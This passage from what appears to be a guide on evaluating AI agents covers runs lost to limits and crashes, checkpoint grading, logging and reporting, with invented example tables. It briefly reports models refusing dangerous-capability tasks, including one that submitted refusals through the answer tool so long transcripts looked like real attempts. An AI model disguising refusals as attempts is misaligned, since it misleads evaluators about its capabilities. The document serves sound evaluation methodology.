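Evaluators can also avoid losing runs by testing their time and resource limits before the main evaluation. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then looked for limits that would not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes timed out and used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

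Most of the remaining errors were refusals or replies that exceeded the output limit, which a longer time limit does not prevent. Terminal-Bench had not enabled a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens and might have prevented some of Sonnet 5's errors. It also removed two tasks because of refusals. Removing them is reasonable for a general benchmark, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, the tasks that trigger refusals may be the ones that matter most.

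A limit may affect the maximum even if it does not affect the average. Suppose doubling the limit would let one run in 100 achieve a new best result. The average pass rate would rise by at most one point, which could look like noise, but 18% of blocks of 20 runs would contain such a run. Evaluators who want to estimate the maximum should therefore check how many runs stop at the limit and what the model was doing in those runs, as well as whether the average has levelled off.

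*Benchmarks as Software* uses a rule that takes less work to apply. It raises a task's limits where necessary so that the reference solution and the grader have at least 1.5 times the resources they need. This makes the task feasible, but an agent that tries a more ambitious method than the reference solution may need more.

*AGIBenchmark* set its time limits so that tokens would run out first. Each run got at least 1.5 times as long as the slowest model needed to use its whole token allowance. No run reached its time limit, even though one operator's laptop went to sleep for about 40 minutes during a run. When no runs time out, an evaluator can concentrate on those that hit a token limit.

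Generous limits cost less than they seem to because agents can stop when they finish. Slow or stuck agents can still be expensive, and *Benchmarks as Software* tested its 32-fold time limit on only some of its agents because of the cost. Changing the limits also means repeating earlier runs. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change requires new runs, regrading of old runs, or neither. A change to an agent's resources always requires new runs.

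### Assigning settings at random

If the evaluator cannot save and continue runs, they can randomly vary a setting across runs to test whether strong runs are more likely to be lost. The setting needs to affect whether a run finishes but not its score, so the number of retries after a failed call is a reasonable choice. In the following invented example, the evaluator randomly assigns 400 runs to few or many retries.

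| Retries | Runs started | Runs lost | Surviving runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 200 | 60 | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| Many | 200 | 4 | 37 of 196 (19%) |

If losses were unrelated to strength, a gap this large between the two percentages would occur by chance in about one in 40 such experiments. The extra retries saved 56 runs and produced 23 more scores above the threshold, which implies that about 41% of the saved runs were strong (95% confidence interval roughly 18% to 64%). The experiment does not measure the strength of the four runs that failed despite many retries.

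Continuing lost runs is much more efficient than the random experiment. Ten continued runs gave an interval of 12% to 74%, which is not much wider than the experiment's, because all ten were lost runs, whereas most runs in the experiment would have survived under either setting.

Randomly assigning memory limits cannot isolate the effect of lost runs in this way, but the comparison still shows the limit's total effect. For time limits, random assignment is unnecessary if the agent doesn't know its limit, because the evaluator can give every run 16 hours and see from the log which ones would have been cut off at eight.

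### Scoring at checkpoints

Saving checkpoints regularly lets the evaluator resume a run after a crash, and grading them gives a partial score that can serve as a lower bound. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a crash destroys at most half an hour of work. Grading the checkpoints usually takes little time or compute compared with running the agent, although some graders are slow. In *Accelerate Bench*, the time allowed for checking a program ranges from 30 minutes to almost 14 hours.

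To reduce the amount of grading, the evaluator can save many states but grade only the last one from each lost run and a sample from surviving runs, which the evaluator needs to learn how runs with a given partial score usually end. Some tasks produce partial scores without extra work. Agents in *Accelerate Bench* can call a public test that rebuilds the program, checks its output and reports its running time, so a stored test result shows how far a lost run had got.

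Evaluators should grade checkpoints without showing the agent the results, because that feedback would make the task easier. They must also watch for false passes. If a grader wrongly accepts 3% of faulty versions, independently each time, a run with 20 faulty checkpoints has a 46% chance of at least one false pass. Regrading the best version several times removes most of this error.

### What the log should record

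A richer log can make it more plausible that losses are MAR. These records are the most useful:

- **The launch list**, stored away from the machines that run the agents, so that crashed runs with no log entry still count.
- **The reason each run ended**, with the original error message.
- **Time, tokens and memory use at each step**, including tokens spent on hidden reasoning.
- **The agent's plan or method**, which can predict both its score and its chance of crashing.
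- **Saved states and partial scores**, written to separate storage during the run.
- **A link between each failed run and its replacement**, so that readers can recover the original loss rate.

*AGIBenchmark* assigns every run exactly one reason for ending by a fixed rule, and separates causes in the model's behaviour from infrastructure faults. These labels can still mislead. One model had 64 runs that ended because it replied with text instead of using a tool, but in 60 of them the text was a tool call in a format the server could not read. The benchmark counted these runs as failures, but an evaluator interested in worst-case capability would treat them as lost, fix the format problem and continue them.

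UK AISI found a similar problem in its cybersecurity tests. The model that refused at least 30% of its attempts often entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers. Those transcripts were about 800 messages long, so they looked like serious attempts until someone read them. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, a robot's vision service went offline, the agent correctly reported this in its answer, and the grader marked it as a failure. The project now treats every episode with such a connection error as inconclusive, whether it succeeded or failed, so that the exclusion doesn't depend directly on the score.

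### What to report

A report should at least state how many runs the evaluator started, how many it lost to each cause, what rule it used to handle the runs lost to each cause, and what the estimate is under two or more assumptions. It should also break down the counts by task or setting. *AOS-Bench* reports that 36 of its 1,345 trials, or under 3%, stopped before grading, but 31 of those came from one of its six settings, where the loss rate was nearly 5%.

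For the example with 200 runs, the estimates could look like this:

| Assumption about the 40 lost runs | Share of all runs above the threshold | Chance for the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None would exceed it | 4% | 34% |
| They resemble the finished runs | 5% | 40% |
| They resemble the ten continued runs | 12% | 72% |
| All would exceed it | 24% | 94% |

The evaluator should report the third row with its interval of 49% to 87%. An evaluator who had continued no runs could report a sensitivity analysis instead. The evaluator should fix the rules for exclusions, reruns and continuations before seeing any scores, and record any later departures, as *AGIBenchmark* did for the sleeping laptop.
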